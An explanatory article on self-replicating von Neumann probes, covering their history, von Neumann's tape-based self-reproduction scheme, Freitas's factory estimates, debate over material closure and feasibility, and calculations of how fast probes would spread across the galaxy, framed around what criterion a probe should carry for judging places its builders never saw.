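# Von Neumann probes and the problem of judging places no one has seen

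## What a von Neumann probe is and what the thought experiment asks

A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star, builds working copies of itself from the asteroids, moons and planets there, and sends the copies on to further stars. Its builders, meaning the people or civilisation that design and launch the first probe, pay for only one craft or a handful. Each round of travel and copying produces a new generation, so the first probe's copies are the second generation and their copies are the third. Nobody has built such a machine. Scientists and engineers have written about it since the 1970s, some to find out whether it could work and others to explore what would follow if it did.

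Astronomers measure the distances involved in light years. A light year is the distance light travels in one year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away, and the Milky Way's disc is roughly 100,000 light years across. The American mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, put the number of stars in the galaxy at about a hundred billion. Builders who sent a separate craft from home to each star would have to make a hundred billion craft. If the probes copy themselves, the builders only have to carry out the first launch, and the rest is mostly a matter of time.

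### One cycle, from arrival to launch

Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) gave the first detailed design, which illustrates what one cycle involves. His probe cruises at about 12 per cent of the speed of light and coasts for 43 years to Barnard's star, some six light years from the Sun. Unlike a craft built only to take pictures, it has to stop and mine, so it turns to point backwards and fires its engines for about four years to slow down. It uses its last fuel to enter orbit around a small moon of a gas giant, a large planet like Jupiter whose atmosphere contains fuel for fusion engines.

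The probe then releases orbiters, balloons and landers to survey the planets and moons, partly to search for life, and mapping satellites look for ore on the moon below. Freitas's schedule does not delay digging until the results are in, so builders who cared about what might live on that moon would have to add the delay themselves.

A package of robots lands, then mines and refines ore, while floating factories in the gas giant's atmosphere collect fuel. Freitas calculated that digging up the ore for one new probe would leave a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. The robots first spend 500 years enlarging themselves into a factory, which takes another 500 years to build the probe, so the first copy leaves for a neighbouring star about a thousand years after the landing.

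The local mission is what the machinery left behind should do besides mining and building, and proposals for it vary widely. Tipler proposed that it explore the system and transmit the results home. He added that it might carry out research impossible in the home system, or build a habitat in space and grow members of the builders' species to live there, starting from synthesised egg cells. The builders put their choice in the mission instructions, the part of the probe's stored description that covers what to do besides travelling and copying.

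### Where the idea came from

The von Neumann probe is named after the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, whose own work on self-reproducing machines was not about spacecraft. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, he became interested in the late 1940s in how to design machines complex enough to solve pressing scientific and engineering problems. He looked to living things for a clue, since they reproduce and some lineages grow more complex over time. In 1948 and 1949 he presented an abstract description of a machine that could build any machine for which it had a description, including itself. It could also do other jobs, which the copying was meant to serve. He also held that a design depends on its surroundings, and that "it's meaningless to say that an automaton is good or bad" until one has specified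 the setting in which it operates.

Freitas and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that they found no evidence that von Neumann ever applied the idea to interstellar exploration, and they consider the name "von Neumann probe" a mistake. The name can also be confusing, because "von Neumann machine" already means an ordinary computer that stores its program in memory. They prefer "self-replicating probe", but "von Neumann probe" is still in common use.

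The idea of sending machines to the stars as envoys has a separate origin. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested listening for radio signals from other civilisations, and the astronomer Frank Drake was preparing to try. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, thought this was unlikely to succeed. If the nearest advanced civilisation is 100 light years away, about a thousand suitable stars lie within the same distance of it. Bracewell doubted that it would run a thousand powerful transmitters for years in the hope that somebody near one of those stars had begun to listen. He thought it more likely to send a modest probe to each star and park it in the habitable zone, the band of orbits with tolerable temperatures. Each probe would listen for radio signals and repeat what it heard, so that the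 inhabitants noticed an odd echo. Once they answered, it would talk with them using information stored on board.

Bracewell's probes do not copy themselves, as Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026) notes, so the senders have to manufacture all thousand. In *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, Francisco Valdes and Robert Freitas (1980) concluded that self-copying probes do better for searches of more than 1,000 stars to distances beyond 100 light years, and Bracewell's example is right at that boundary.

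In 1974, the computer scientist Michael Arbib imagined a machine that would travel between the stars and synthesise copies of itself from interstellar gas. Each machine would reproduce after travelling a fixed distance, so that a sphere of them would spread outward at constant density. Freitas and Merkle credit Arbib as the first scientist to propose combining self-copying with star travel, though they point to earlier science fiction that used the idea. Arbib also worried about the machines, asking, "What if they start to mutate?" The writers Nigel Calder and Chris Boyce wrote about self-copying probes in books published in 1978 and 1979.

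The physicist Freeman Dyson, drawing on von Neumann's 1948 lecture, proposed a very small self-copying craft that would stay within the solar system. Centauri Dreams' *Space Butterfly* (2024) describes his "Astrochicken" as a genetically engineered, one-kilogram probe bound for Uranus. It would be part organism and part electronics, with a plant component that lived on sunlight. A radio signal reaches Uranus in under three hours, so if an Astrochicken came across something puzzling, its operators could study the data and send new orders the same day. This would make it much easier to instruct than a probe at another star.

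Two 1980 papers, one by Freitas and one by Tipler, gave the interstellar version its familiar form. Freitas set out to show that a self-copying starprobe was plausible, and he thanked Bracewell, whose scepticism in conversation had prompted the paper. He began with Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, and added what the craft would need to stop and reproduce. Tipler's probe carried a machine with human-level intelligence, which he called a von Neumann machine. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* reproduces an English wording that describes it as a constructor "capable of making any device, given the construction materials and a construction program". Tipler argued that a civilisation with such probes would have explored the whole galaxy within 300 million years, and that their absence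 from the solar system is therefore evidence that no such civilisation exists. Later writers have often credited him with inventing the probe. According to Freitas and Merkle, he had inadvertently left out the earlier work and corrected the omission 13 years later.

The von Neumann probe therefore serves several different purposes. As an engineering proposal, its success depends on masses, refining rates and repairs. Tipler's argument about extraterrestrials needs much less engineering detail, but it also assumes that somebody would have launched such a probe and that we would have noticed it. The probe can also be used to test instructions, by asking what one would tell a machine that must act alone for millions of years. This use has no founding paper. Parts of it appear in writing on probes, on the search for life and on subjects unrelated to space, so it would be wrong to credit the whole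 to von Neumann, Freitas or Tipler.

### A scenario in round numbers

In the standard scenario, a probe travels at a tenth of the speed of light and hops 10 light years at a time, so each flight takes 100 years. Building the copies takes another 500 years, so a generation lasts 600 years. A line of probes crossing the galaxy's disc in a straight line would need 10,000 generations, or six million years.

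These are simplifications. Freitas's design needed a thousand years to make the first copy, twice the figure here. Tipler, in his faster case, assumed half the cruising speed but hops of only 5 light years and 100 years of building, which gives a generation of 200 years. Actual spacecraft are far slower than either scenario assumes. By Tipler's figure, the Voyager craft leave the solar system at about 0.00006 of the speed of light, so a hop of 10 light years would take them some 170,000 years. The scenario also ignores the time spent speeding up and slowing down, and it assumes that no probe breaks. These simplifications matter little for a test of instructions, because the probes would still spend millions of years crossing the galaxy if the building time were doubled or halved.

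### What remains once the machine works

The question in the thought experiment is what criterion a probe should carry, assuming it flies, mines, copies itself without error and does exactly what its instructions require. A criterion here is the rule in the mission instructions that turns what a probe observes into a verdict, such as "alive" or "worth protecting". A probe ordered to leave living things alone will leave alone whatever its criterion counts as living, so if the criterion is a bad one, the probe will dig up something it should have spared without malfunctioning.

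Bracewell's probe already had a criterion, although he did not use the word. To find out whether a star had a technological society, it would listen for narrow-band radio emission of the kind that Earth gave off in 1960. Earth was Bracewell's only home example, meaning a case that the builders could examine and label before launch. If the same probe had been parked near Earth in 1800, it would have detected no such emission and reported that nobody was there, despite the planet's cities, ships and libraries.

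That is hardly an error for Bracewell's purpose, because he was looking for somebody to talk to, and people without radio cannot reply to a radio message. The same rule would be disastrous in a probe ordered to mine only where nobody lives, because the probe could mine a planet whose people have no radio. The rule and the planet are the same in both missions, but the builders use the verdict differently.

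Crystals grow by a kind of self-copying, but von Neumann set them aside as trivial. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the reproduction that interested him had to allow changes that pass to the offspring. This distinction was a sensible way to define a research topic, but he never meant it to settle what a probe may mine and what it must leave alone, so nobody should assume that it does. A warm sea under the ice of some distant moon might be full of chemical structures that grow, divide and repair themselves but pass on no variations. Von Neumann's test would group them with crystals, yet many biologists would want to study them further before anyone sent in mining robots. The sea is an unseen case, a situation that differs from the home examples in some way that may matter to the verdict.

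The early probe literature came close to this question. In a short passage on ethics near the end of his paper, Freitas asked whether a probe may convert part of a foreign system to its own purposes, whether it matters if the planets have intelligent inhabitants, and whether a system may be appropriated if its inhabitants fall below some threshold of intellect. He also asked whether the builders should program in a response to the discovery of life, perhaps something like the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. He did not answer these questions. Tipler suggested in passing that civilisations could agree to build colonies only around stars whose planets are uninhabited. That rule seems modest, but it would work only if a machine could tell whether a planet is inhabited.

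The builders could try to leave the hard cases until they arise. This might work for the first few generations, since a probe 10 light years away can send a question home and have the answer in 20 years, which is short compared with the five centuries spent building. The thousandth generation, if it has travelled straight outward, is 10,000 light years away and would wait 20,000 years for an answer, and there may be nobody left to reply. Tipler noted that once launched, the probes would continue even if the civilisation that sent them died out. Since every copy carries the same mission instructions, a criterion that goes wrong in one kind of place will go wrong again at every star where a probe meets that kind of place.

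## How a probe could build a copy of itself

Any machine that builds to order needs a description of what it is building. If it is building a copy of itself, the description is one of the parts to be copied, so a complete description seems to need a description of itself, which needs its own description, and so on without end. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), which came out of a summer study in 1980, lists this regress among the usual arguments that machines cannot reproduce. Another of these arguments is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line does when it makes cars.

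Von Neumann thought this second argument was right about simple machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that below some minimum number of parts "complication is degenerative", so each machine builds a simpler one. Above that minimum, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. He never worked out the number, but he designed a machine that exceeds it.

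### One tape, used in two ways

His answer to the regress was to use the description twice, in two different ways. The design, as *From Idea to Reality* sets it out, has three working units and a tape. The constructor, A, can build any machine whose description it reads from a tape. The copier, B, can duplicate any tape. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. The tape contains a description of A, B and C, and nothing about the tape itself. One cycle then goes like this:

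1. C switches on A, which reads the tape as a list of instructions and builds a second A, B and C from the material around it. The new machine has no tape yet, so it cannot do anything.
2. C switches on B, which goes along the original tape again and makes a duplicate, symbol by symbol. B does not carry out any of the instructions.
3. C puts the duplicate tape into the new machine.
4. C switches the new machine on, and it can now do everything the first one could.

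Let φ(X) be a tape that describes a machine X. Given φ(X), A builds X and B makes another φ(X). The starting machine is A + B + C + φ(A + B + C), and the cycle produces a second one. This avoids an infinite regress because B can copy a tape without needing a description of it. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it unread for their offspring. Von Neumann devised this scheme five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

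According to Freitas and Merkle, von Neumann's original version carried two copies of the instructions, one to build from and one to duplicate. One copy is logically enough, but the second addressed the worry that the building stage might corrupt a single copy before the offspring received it.

A machine could also copy itself without a tape, by inspecting its own parts. Freitas describes a scheme by the researcher Laing in which the machine consists of two parallel strings of components. The first string examines the second, which stays passive, and builds a copy of it. Then they swap roles. This also avoids the regress, since no part has to examine itself while it is working. The drawback for a probe is that a worn machine would use its own worn parts as the pattern for new ones. A tape preserves the original design, provided it is copied accurately.

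Von Neumann worked out the details for an imaginary machine on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states. The machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of his day. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995. Its body took up 6,329 squares, and the tape describing it took up 145,315, more than twenty times as many.

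The grid model shows that a machine can copy itself in principle, but it leaves most of the practical questions open. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design makes no provision for fuel, energy or maintenance, and that damage from outside would easily stop it. NASA's study adds that the constructor has no general way to find out what is already in the squares where it will build, so it has to assume they are empty. This is a limitation of one mathematical model, but a probe that made the same assumption about a moon could destroy whatever was there.

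### Where the mission instructions go

Von Neumann also wanted his machines to do other jobs, so he allowed for a further part, D, which can be any machine. The tape now describes A, B, C and D together, and the cycle runs as before. It starts with one A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D) and ends with two.

In a von Neumann probe, D would include the engines, telescopes and landers, and whatever controls them. The mission instructions are in the part of the tape that describes D, so if the builders want the probe to search for life, or to keep its miners away from certain places, they have to write that there.

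This arrangement lets the builders change D without redesigning A, B or C, but it also means that copying does not test whether D is any good. If D contains a criterion that classes a living reef as limestone, A will build it and B will copy its description just as well as they would for a better D, and the new probe will leave on schedule. If B miscopies part of D's description on the tape, the new probe may also fly and reproduce normally while following different instructions.

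### What the probe has to find or make for itself

Von Neumann supplied his machine with an unlimited stock of ready-made parts, but warned that making the parts too large could "lose the problem". NASA's study gives an extreme case, a robot that reproduces by plugging a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. The self-copying robots built so far also assemble their copies from prefabricated parts, according to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020).

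A probe at another star has no stockroom. The share of its parts, materials and processes that it can supply from local resources is its closure. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, treats closure of matter, energy and information as necessary for self-copying, and NASA's study separates parts from materials. All four are easy to underestimate:

- Closure of matter requires local rock, ice and gas to contain every element in the design, in a form that the machines can extract. The same goes for any chemicals that refining uses up.
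- Closure of parts requires the machines to make every component of the next probe, and also every component of the machines that make components.
- Closure of energy requires the probe to gather enough power for mining, refining and building, including the building of the next power plant.
- Closure of information requires a stored description that covers everything the probe has to make and how to make it. The probe must also be able to manufacture a blank memory to hold the copy.

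Filling one gap often opens others. If the factory cannot make a bearing, its designers can add a machine that grinds bearings, but the factory must then also make that machine's bearings, motor and grinding wheel. Each addition also lengthens the description and uses more power. Ellery therefore recommends a short list of materials and technologies that each do several jobs. In his scheme, vacuum tube technology is used both for computing and for converting heat into electricity, and the motors that move the robots also drive the flywheels that store energy.

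NASA's study proposed to reach full closure by gradually reducing the help engineers gave. At first, they would give a robot arm all the parts of a second arm. It would assemble them, copy its program into the new arm and switch it on. The new arm would then have to build a third. The study called this step the "Fertility Test", because a machine has not reproduced if its copy cannot make copies. In the next phase the arm would also make other useful products. After that the engineers would supply only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so the system would need machines that could make both its parts and their own. In the last phase, which the study expected to be the hardest, the engineers would supply only ores and soil.

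### Freitas's probe and the lunar factory

Freitas's 1980 probe was meant to work entirely at that last level. With full tanks it weighs 10.7 million tonnes, of which 10.1 million tonnes is fusion fuel from a gas giant's atmosphere. The remaining 560,000 tonnes has to come almost entirely from the small moon where the probe lands. Copying begins with a 443-tonne package of machinery called SEED, which grows into a 346,000-tonne FACTORY in the first half of the thousand-year cycle. The FACTORY builds the new probe in the second half.

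The growth phase saves time. Freitas calculated that if SEED started on the new probe as soon as it landed, with only the machines it had brought, the job would take 390,000 years. Letting the machinery multiply first cuts the total to 1,000 years. This requires growth of 1.3 per cent a year, which he considered modest for automated industry.

FACTORY consists of 13 kinds of robot, which shows how misleading it can be to think of a probe as one machine giving birth to another. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) criticises the habit of picturing the probe as something like a bacterium. It proposes instead a collection of different machines that can reproduce only as a group. Freitas's estimates for some of the main ones were as follows:

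| Machines | Job | Mass in SEED (tonnes) | Mass in FACTORY (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | Refine ore | 111 | 59,100 |
| Aerostats | Collect fuel in the gas giant's atmosphere | 54 | 101,000 |
| Tankers | Carry fuel to the moon | 0 | 71,600 |
| Wardens | Maintain and repair | A few, taken over from the ship | 39,100 |
| Computers | Control the work and store the description | 64 | 7,600 |
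| Fabricators and assemblers | Make parts and put them together | 165 | 54 |

Fabricators and assemblers make up more than a third of SEED because electronics are slow to make. By Freitas's figures, a one-tonne robot could make about 50 tonnes of ordinary parts a year but only about 30 kilograms of electronics. The growing factory needs about 11,000 tonnes of computers and spares. Making them from the start would have required 709 tonnes of fabricators alone, which is more than the whole of SEED. Freitas instead has half of the allotted robots spend 267 years making more robots like themselves before they switch to electronics. The new probe needs only about 75 tonnes of electronics, so the finished factory needs fewer of these robots than SEED had.

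Rare elements also increase the amount of ore the factory must process. Aluminium makes up about two thirds of the probe's dry mass, and about 2 kilograms of rock a second would supply all of it. Molybdenum makes up only about a ninth, but it is so scarce in asteroid-like rock that the factory has to process 2,540 kilograms a second to get enough. That is about two thirds of the total for all elements, which is 3,860 kilograms a second, or some 60 billion tonnes over 500 years. Freitas considered making rare elements from common ones in a nuclear reactor, but the power supply would have weighed nearly seven times as much as FACTORY.

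These figures assume that the probe can find a moon about 100 kilometres across with the composition of an average asteroid. If the real moon had half as much molybdenum, the probe would have to dig twice as much to get it, and it might make sense to use a different alloy. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies adapting the design to the resources of the star system it reaches as the main challenge for the AI on a self-copying probe. So even copying itself requires the probe to make judgements about places its builders have never seen. The probe gets some feedback on its choice of alloy, since a bad one will crack when the robots test it, but it may never find out that it dug up something it should have left alone.

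For the stored description, Freitas allowed 10,000 bits per kilogram of machinery, which comes to about 9 trillion bits, or a little over a terabyte. A fingernail-sized memory card now holds about as much. With the magnetic storage of 1980, SEED's six copies weighed 54 tonnes. Following von Neumann's solution, each of these memories contains instructions for copying its contents onto a blank memory, not a full description of itself.

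Freitas himself said that his design was not a set of blueprints. He scaled most of the masses up from the Daedalus study. That study did not specify materials for everything, so he had to estimate the ingredients for about 55 per cent of the probe's dry mass, using total US consumption in the mid-1970s as a guide to what a factory needs. He estimated output by assuming that a one-tonne robot would replace each human worker. These estimates give a fair idea of how much rock and time such a project might take, but they do not establish that the 13 kinds of robot could make every part of one another.

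NASA's summer study, whose team included Freitas, took place the same year and applied similar ideas to the Moon. In one of its designs, a 100-ton seed lands on the lunar surface and expands outward in a circle. Paving robots lay a platform, mining robots bring in soil, and the robots navigate using a network of radio beacons. One sector of the platform turns the soil into elements and process chemicals, another makes parts and electronics, and a third assembles them. The design also includes a power plant and computers.

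The study's other design builds whole factories instead of enlarging one. Each factory makes three copies of itself and then switches to making useful products. There are 40 factories after three generations if each builds its copies at the same time, or 326 after nine rounds if each builds them one after another. Each factory also makes the extra solar power equipment that its copies will need. The reference power station in the design had an output of tens of gigawatts and covered tens of square kilometres.

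A calculation that Freitas and Merkle report shows why copying is attractive. The Telefactors Working Group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon with a 100-ton payload. Without self-copying, it would take 6,000 years, at about 167 tons a year. If the payload could instead double itself every year, a rate chosen here only for illustration, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years. At the same output per factory, they could make the million tons in another six years.

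A lunar factory also has an easier task than a probe, because Earth can send the factory whatever it fails to make, while a probe at another star will receive no supplies. Designers of such systems call these deliveries "vitamins".

### A small probe that copies most of itself

Borgue and Hein designed a much more modest probe, based on the technology of 2020 or soon after. It weighs less than 100 kilograms, and its main body is about the size of a very large suitcase. It visits asteroids, picks up material with a robotic arm and mixes metal powder with an organic binder to make a printable clay. A small printer turns the clay into flat parts, which the arm then assembles. The thrusters heat water and expel it as steam.

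The probe can reproduce 47 of the 70 kilograms in its mass budget, or about 70 per cent. It makes its own frames, brackets and antennas, and the mechanical parts of the printer, the arm and the thrusters. It does not make computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers, optics, or the circuits and power cables inside its motors. The first probe has to bring enough of these from Earth for every copy.

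The designers didn't try to make the last few kilograms locally because that would have required a much bigger machine that was harder to reproduce. The clay printer weighs 5 kilograms and uses 50 watts. A printer that melts metal powder with a laser makes stronger parts, but weighs over 100 kilograms and uses a kilowatt. Printers for solar cells and electronics are also heavy and complicated, and a probe that carried one would have to be able to copy it.

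The probe also has to stay in the solar system because it needs sunlight, which weakens from about 1,370 watts per square metre near Earth to 50 near Jupiter, and asteroids contain too little uranium to replace solar power. Operators on Earth would keep some control, including part of the navigation, because Borgue and Hein judged that AI in 2020 could not run a large factory by itself. AI has advanced a lot since then, so its limitations may now be less of an obstacle than mining and printing.

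They expected that such a probe could fly within ten years and would be useful mainly as a demonstration. On launch costs alone, the probe becomes cheaper than sending ordinary probes only after about 17 copies. Each copy saves very little launch mass because an ordinary probe, without mining and printing equipment, would weigh just 25 kilograms. Raising the share of itself that the probe can reproduce from 70 to 75 per cent would lower the break-even point to seven copies, and 90 per cent would lower it to four.

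For an interstellar probe, the exact percentage matters much less than whether it reaches 100. A one-tonne probe that can make all but 10 kilograms of each copy from local material has a closure of 99 per cent by mass, far better than Borgue and Hein's. If it leaves home with 50 kilograms of the parts it cannot make, it can build five copies. After that, neither the probe nor its copies can build any more.

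Sharing the stock differently still yields only five copies. The first probe could build all five itself, or build one and pass on the remaining 40 kilograms. That copy would then build another and pass on 30 kilograms, and so on until the fifth copy receives nothing. With hops of 10 light years, this line of copies would end 50 light years from home.

A stock of S kilograms of imported parts is enough for S/m copies, rounded down, where m is the mass of imported parts in each copy. With a 50-kilogram stock, reducing m from 10 kilograms to one would allow 50 copies instead of five. To make a million copies with 10 kilograms of imported parts in each, the first probe would have to carry 10,000 tonnes of them. The limit disappears only when m is zero, which the popular picture of probes filling the galaxy assumes, although the parts that are hardest to make locally, such as microchips, often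 weigh so little that they barely affect a mass budget.

### How near are such machines?

Ellery, who works at Carleton University in Ottawa, believes the remaining gap is small. He argues that any robot is an arrangement of electric motors controlled by electronics. A system that could print motors and electronic switches from local material could therefore make mining robots, refineries, printers, assemblers and copies of itself. He expects replication to take a few years at most, compared with Freitas's figure of a thousand years.

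Ellery's group has printed most of a working electric motor, deposited molten aluminium directly on silicone plastic, and used a printed motor to fold two hinged panels into place. The motor still had wound coils, and people had to do some of the assembly. For the electronics, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which need few materials and far less exacting conditions than silicon chips. As of 2022, the group had not printed one. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) still describes self-replication as a near-term capability and suggests that it may arrive before interstellar propulsion does. SpaceX stated an interest in the idea in 2026, but this is not evidence that the machines will work.

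Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, is much less hopeful. Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, thinks that writers on probes hide the hardest part in the phrase "mines local material and builds a copy". He does not claim that physics forbids self-replication. His article contains no calculations, but he asks for some that he has not been able to find.

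Refineries on Earth rely on ore that has been concentrated between digging and smelting, usually by letting heavy grains settle or floating minerals in water. An asteroid has hardly any gravity and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields might concentrate ore there, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale in microgravity, and Marinko says both work poorly on fine, clinging dust.

Ellery can partly avoid this problem by choosing his asteroid. The one he treats as typical is half iron-nickel-cobalt alloy, so much of the metal needs no smelting. Carbon monoxide combines with nickel at 55 °C and ordinary pressure, and with iron at 175 °C and 100 times that pressure, so a plant can separate the two chemically, without settling tanks. Aluminium is harder to extract because it is in silicate minerals, which the machines have to sort from the rest. Commenters on Marinko's article suggested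 spinning the equipment to create artificial gravity, and Ellery's 2025 paper favours manufacturing on the Moon, which has some gravity of its own. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has yet used them to build a working plant.

Marinko's next concern is that a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace. On Earth this goes unnoticed because there is always another furnace. A probe could bring its first furnace, but it would have to reline it and build others while recycling almost all of its chemicals. Marinko knows of no study that sets out each step in a process flowsheet, even for turning asteroid iron into finished machine parts.

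Ellery offers more here than Marinko's article suggests. He gives reactions, temperatures and catalysts for a network of processes in which the waste from one feeds another. To extract metals, he would use an electrical process in molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000 °C. It does not consume the salt, and it leaves the metal as a powder ready for printing. This avoids melting the metal, but the plant still needs a vessel that can hold hot salt for years, and one of his other reactions runs at 1,600 °C. His materials list includes alumina and tungsten for high temperatures, but this only partly answers Marinko's question about how the system makes the lining, how long it lasts and what is lost in each cycle.

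They disagree most sharply about the parts that a nearly complete system cannot make. According to Marinko, the NASA study assumed a closure of roughly 90 to 96 per cent, with Earth supplying the rest. He objects that the missing few per cent are the hardest items to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. A modern chip factory draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and he writes that shrinking it to fit inside a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem". Freitas's numbers partly support Marinko, since electronics already dominated the manufacturing equipment in SEED. Chips have also become much harder to make since 1980.

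Marinko is less convincing on insulation. He points out that nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic, which depends on a petrochemical industry and ultimately on ancient life. But carbon compounds are common in asteroids, as several of his readers replied, and they can form without life. Ellery's list also includes silicone plastics, made from silicon and simple gases, as well as glass and ceramics. The probe would still need a chemical plant to make these materials and a way to coat fine wire, which would be hard to engineer, but much easier than a chip factory.

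Ellery avoids the need for a chip factory by using vacuum tubes instead of chips. These might be enough to control a motor or a furnace, but he also thinks an interstellar probe must be intelligent enough to interpret images, plan, learn and form hypotheses. Vacuum tubes are bulky, and he hopes to save space by wiring them as analogue neural networks, but he has not shown that such a machine could do all this. The builders might have to choose between a probe that can make its own computers and a more intelligent one that cannot. This choice would also affect the mission instructions, because a generation of probes that can only build weak computers could not apply a criterion that needs a powerful one.

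Marinko considers ageing the hardest problem. Radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, metals grow fine whiskers that cause short circuits, and moving parts can weld themselves together in a vacuum. The longest-working spacecraft, the Voyagers, have lasted roughly 50 years, partly because their operators switched instruments off.

Ellery replies, in effect, that a machine able to build a copy of itself can also repair itself. Freitas calculated that FACTORY would need 154,000 tonnes of workshops and spare parts over its 500 years of production, and would replace its fleet of floating fuel plants 26 times. He got the figure for spares by extending a 50-year allowance from Daedalus in proportion to time, which assumes that a factory breaks down no more often in its fifth century than in its first. Self-repair also depends on closure, since a probe can replace a failed chip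 only if it can make a new one.

Between stars, the probe has no ore from which to make new parts and must rely on the spares it carries. A faster probe has to survive less ageing before it can start making new parts. Marinko considers a voyage of tens of thousands of years. A probe that took that long to travel 10 light years would be moving at a thousandth of the speed of light or less. Freitas's probe would reach Barnard's star in about 50 years, roughly as long as the Voyagers have already lasted.

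## How fast probes would spread through the galaxy

The front speed is the average speed at which the edge of the explored region advances, including the time spent building copies. Let h be the length of a hop, v the cruising speed and T the building time. A generation lasts h/v + T, and the front advances by h in that time, so:

front speed = h / (h/v + T)

In the standard scenario, the front advances 10 light years every 600 years, which is a sixtieth of the speed of light. The number of generations is the total distance divided by h, and it doesn't depend on the cruising speed or the building time. The table below changes one input at a time.

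| Case | Length of a generation (years) | Time to cross 100,000 light years (million years) | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scenario | 600 | 6 | 10,000 |
| Cruising speed doubled to 0.2 of light speed | 550 | 5.5 | 10,000 |
| Building time halved to 250 years | 350 | 3.5 | 10,000 |
| Hop doubled to 20 light years | 700 | 3.5 | 5,000 |
| Cruising speed cut to 0.01 of light speed | 1,500 | 15 | 10,000 |
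| Cruising speed cut to 0.001 of light speed | 10,500 | 105 | 10,000 |
| Voyager's speed, 0.00006 of light speed | about 167,000 | about 1,700 | 10,000 |

Doubling the cruising speed saves only half a million years, because the probes spend five sixths of each generation building. Even near the speed of light, they would need 5.1 million years. Halving the building time saves 2.5 million years. Doubling the length of each hop saves just as much and also halves the number of generations, but each probe then has to survive twice as long between stars.

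Flight and building take equal time when v equals h/T, which is 2 per cent of the speed of light in this scenario. Below that speed, flight takes up most of each generation, and at Voyager's speed the building time hardly matters. For fast probes, engineers' disagreement about building time affects the crossing time more than the engine does. With the standard hop and speed, Freitas's building time of a thousand years would give a crossing time of 11 million years, while five years, in line with Ellery's more optimistic view, would give just over one million.

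The straight line is also a simplification, because stars do not lie in a row 10 light years apart and a real chain of probes would zigzag. If that made the route 50% longer, the crossing would take nine million years and 15,000 generations.

These short times depend on the distance probes must cover, not on exponential growth. If the number of probes doubled every 600 years, it would pass a hundred billion, about one for each star in the galaxy, after 37 doublings, which would take about 22,000 years. By then the front of the expansion would have moved only about 370 light years. Martin Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* gives a figure of about 15,000 stars within 100 light years of Earth, so a sphere 370 light years in radius would contain fewer than a million. The probes would soon run out of new stars within reach. After that, their number could grow only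 as fast as the explored volume, which increases with the cube of the elapsed time, then with its square once the front has filled the thickness of the galactic disc.

### What the published estimates assume

*Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (Bjørk, 2007) gives Tipler's estimates for the whole galaxy as 4 million to 300 million years, depending on the probes' speed. The lower figure matches his faster case, in which the front advances 5 light years every 200 years. The upper figure assumes "present-day rocket technology", in a passage that Quotewise reproduces. Tipler added that the initial investment would be less than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. To cross 100,000 light years in 300 million years, the front would have to average one three-thousandth of the speed of light, which is more than five times Voyager's speed and faster than any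 craft that has left the solar system.

Bjørk simulated exploration by probes that do not copy themselves. A host probe flies to a region at a tenth of the speed of light and releases eight smaller probes. These fly past 40,000 stars without stopping, return to the host for maintenance and move on with it to the next region. Eight hosts took 292 million years to cover 10,000 such regions, about 4 per cent of the total. With 200 hosts, the same task took 15.2 million years, but each of the 1,600 small probes had to visit 250,000 stars, and Bjørk assumed that none ever failed. Self-copying probes with the same cruising speed would cross the whole galaxy in less than half the time the 200 hosts took, even if they stopped for 500 years at every star.

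Researchers have also simulated ways to speed up slow probes. In a slingshot, a probe falls past a moving star and leaves in a new direction. It departs at the same speed relative to the star, but can gain speed relative to the galaxy by picking up some of the star's motion. Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, simulated a single probe visiting a million stars. Its engine could reach 0.00003 of the speed of light, roughly the speed of current spacecraft. The tour took 45 billion years under engine power alone, more than three times the age of the universe. Slingshots cut this to 399 million years, but a probe that always chose the star offering the biggest boost needed 20 billion years because it kept crossing the simulated region to reach those stars.

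Gravitational slingshots only help slow probes. A fast probe passes the star too quickly for gravity to bend its path much, and Forgan and colleagues found that the gain in speed becomes negligible above about 1 per cent of the speed of light. For a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, their formula gives a gain of at most 0.04 per cent from a star like the Sun. Slingshots would therefore make no practical difference in the standard scenario.

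Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, repeated the experiment with probes that copy themselves, among 200,000 stars. Copying cut the exploration time for probes under engine power from about 10 billion years to between 5 and 10 million years. For probes using slingshots, the time fell from about 100 million years to one million. They concluded that copying shortens exploration much more than slingshots do.

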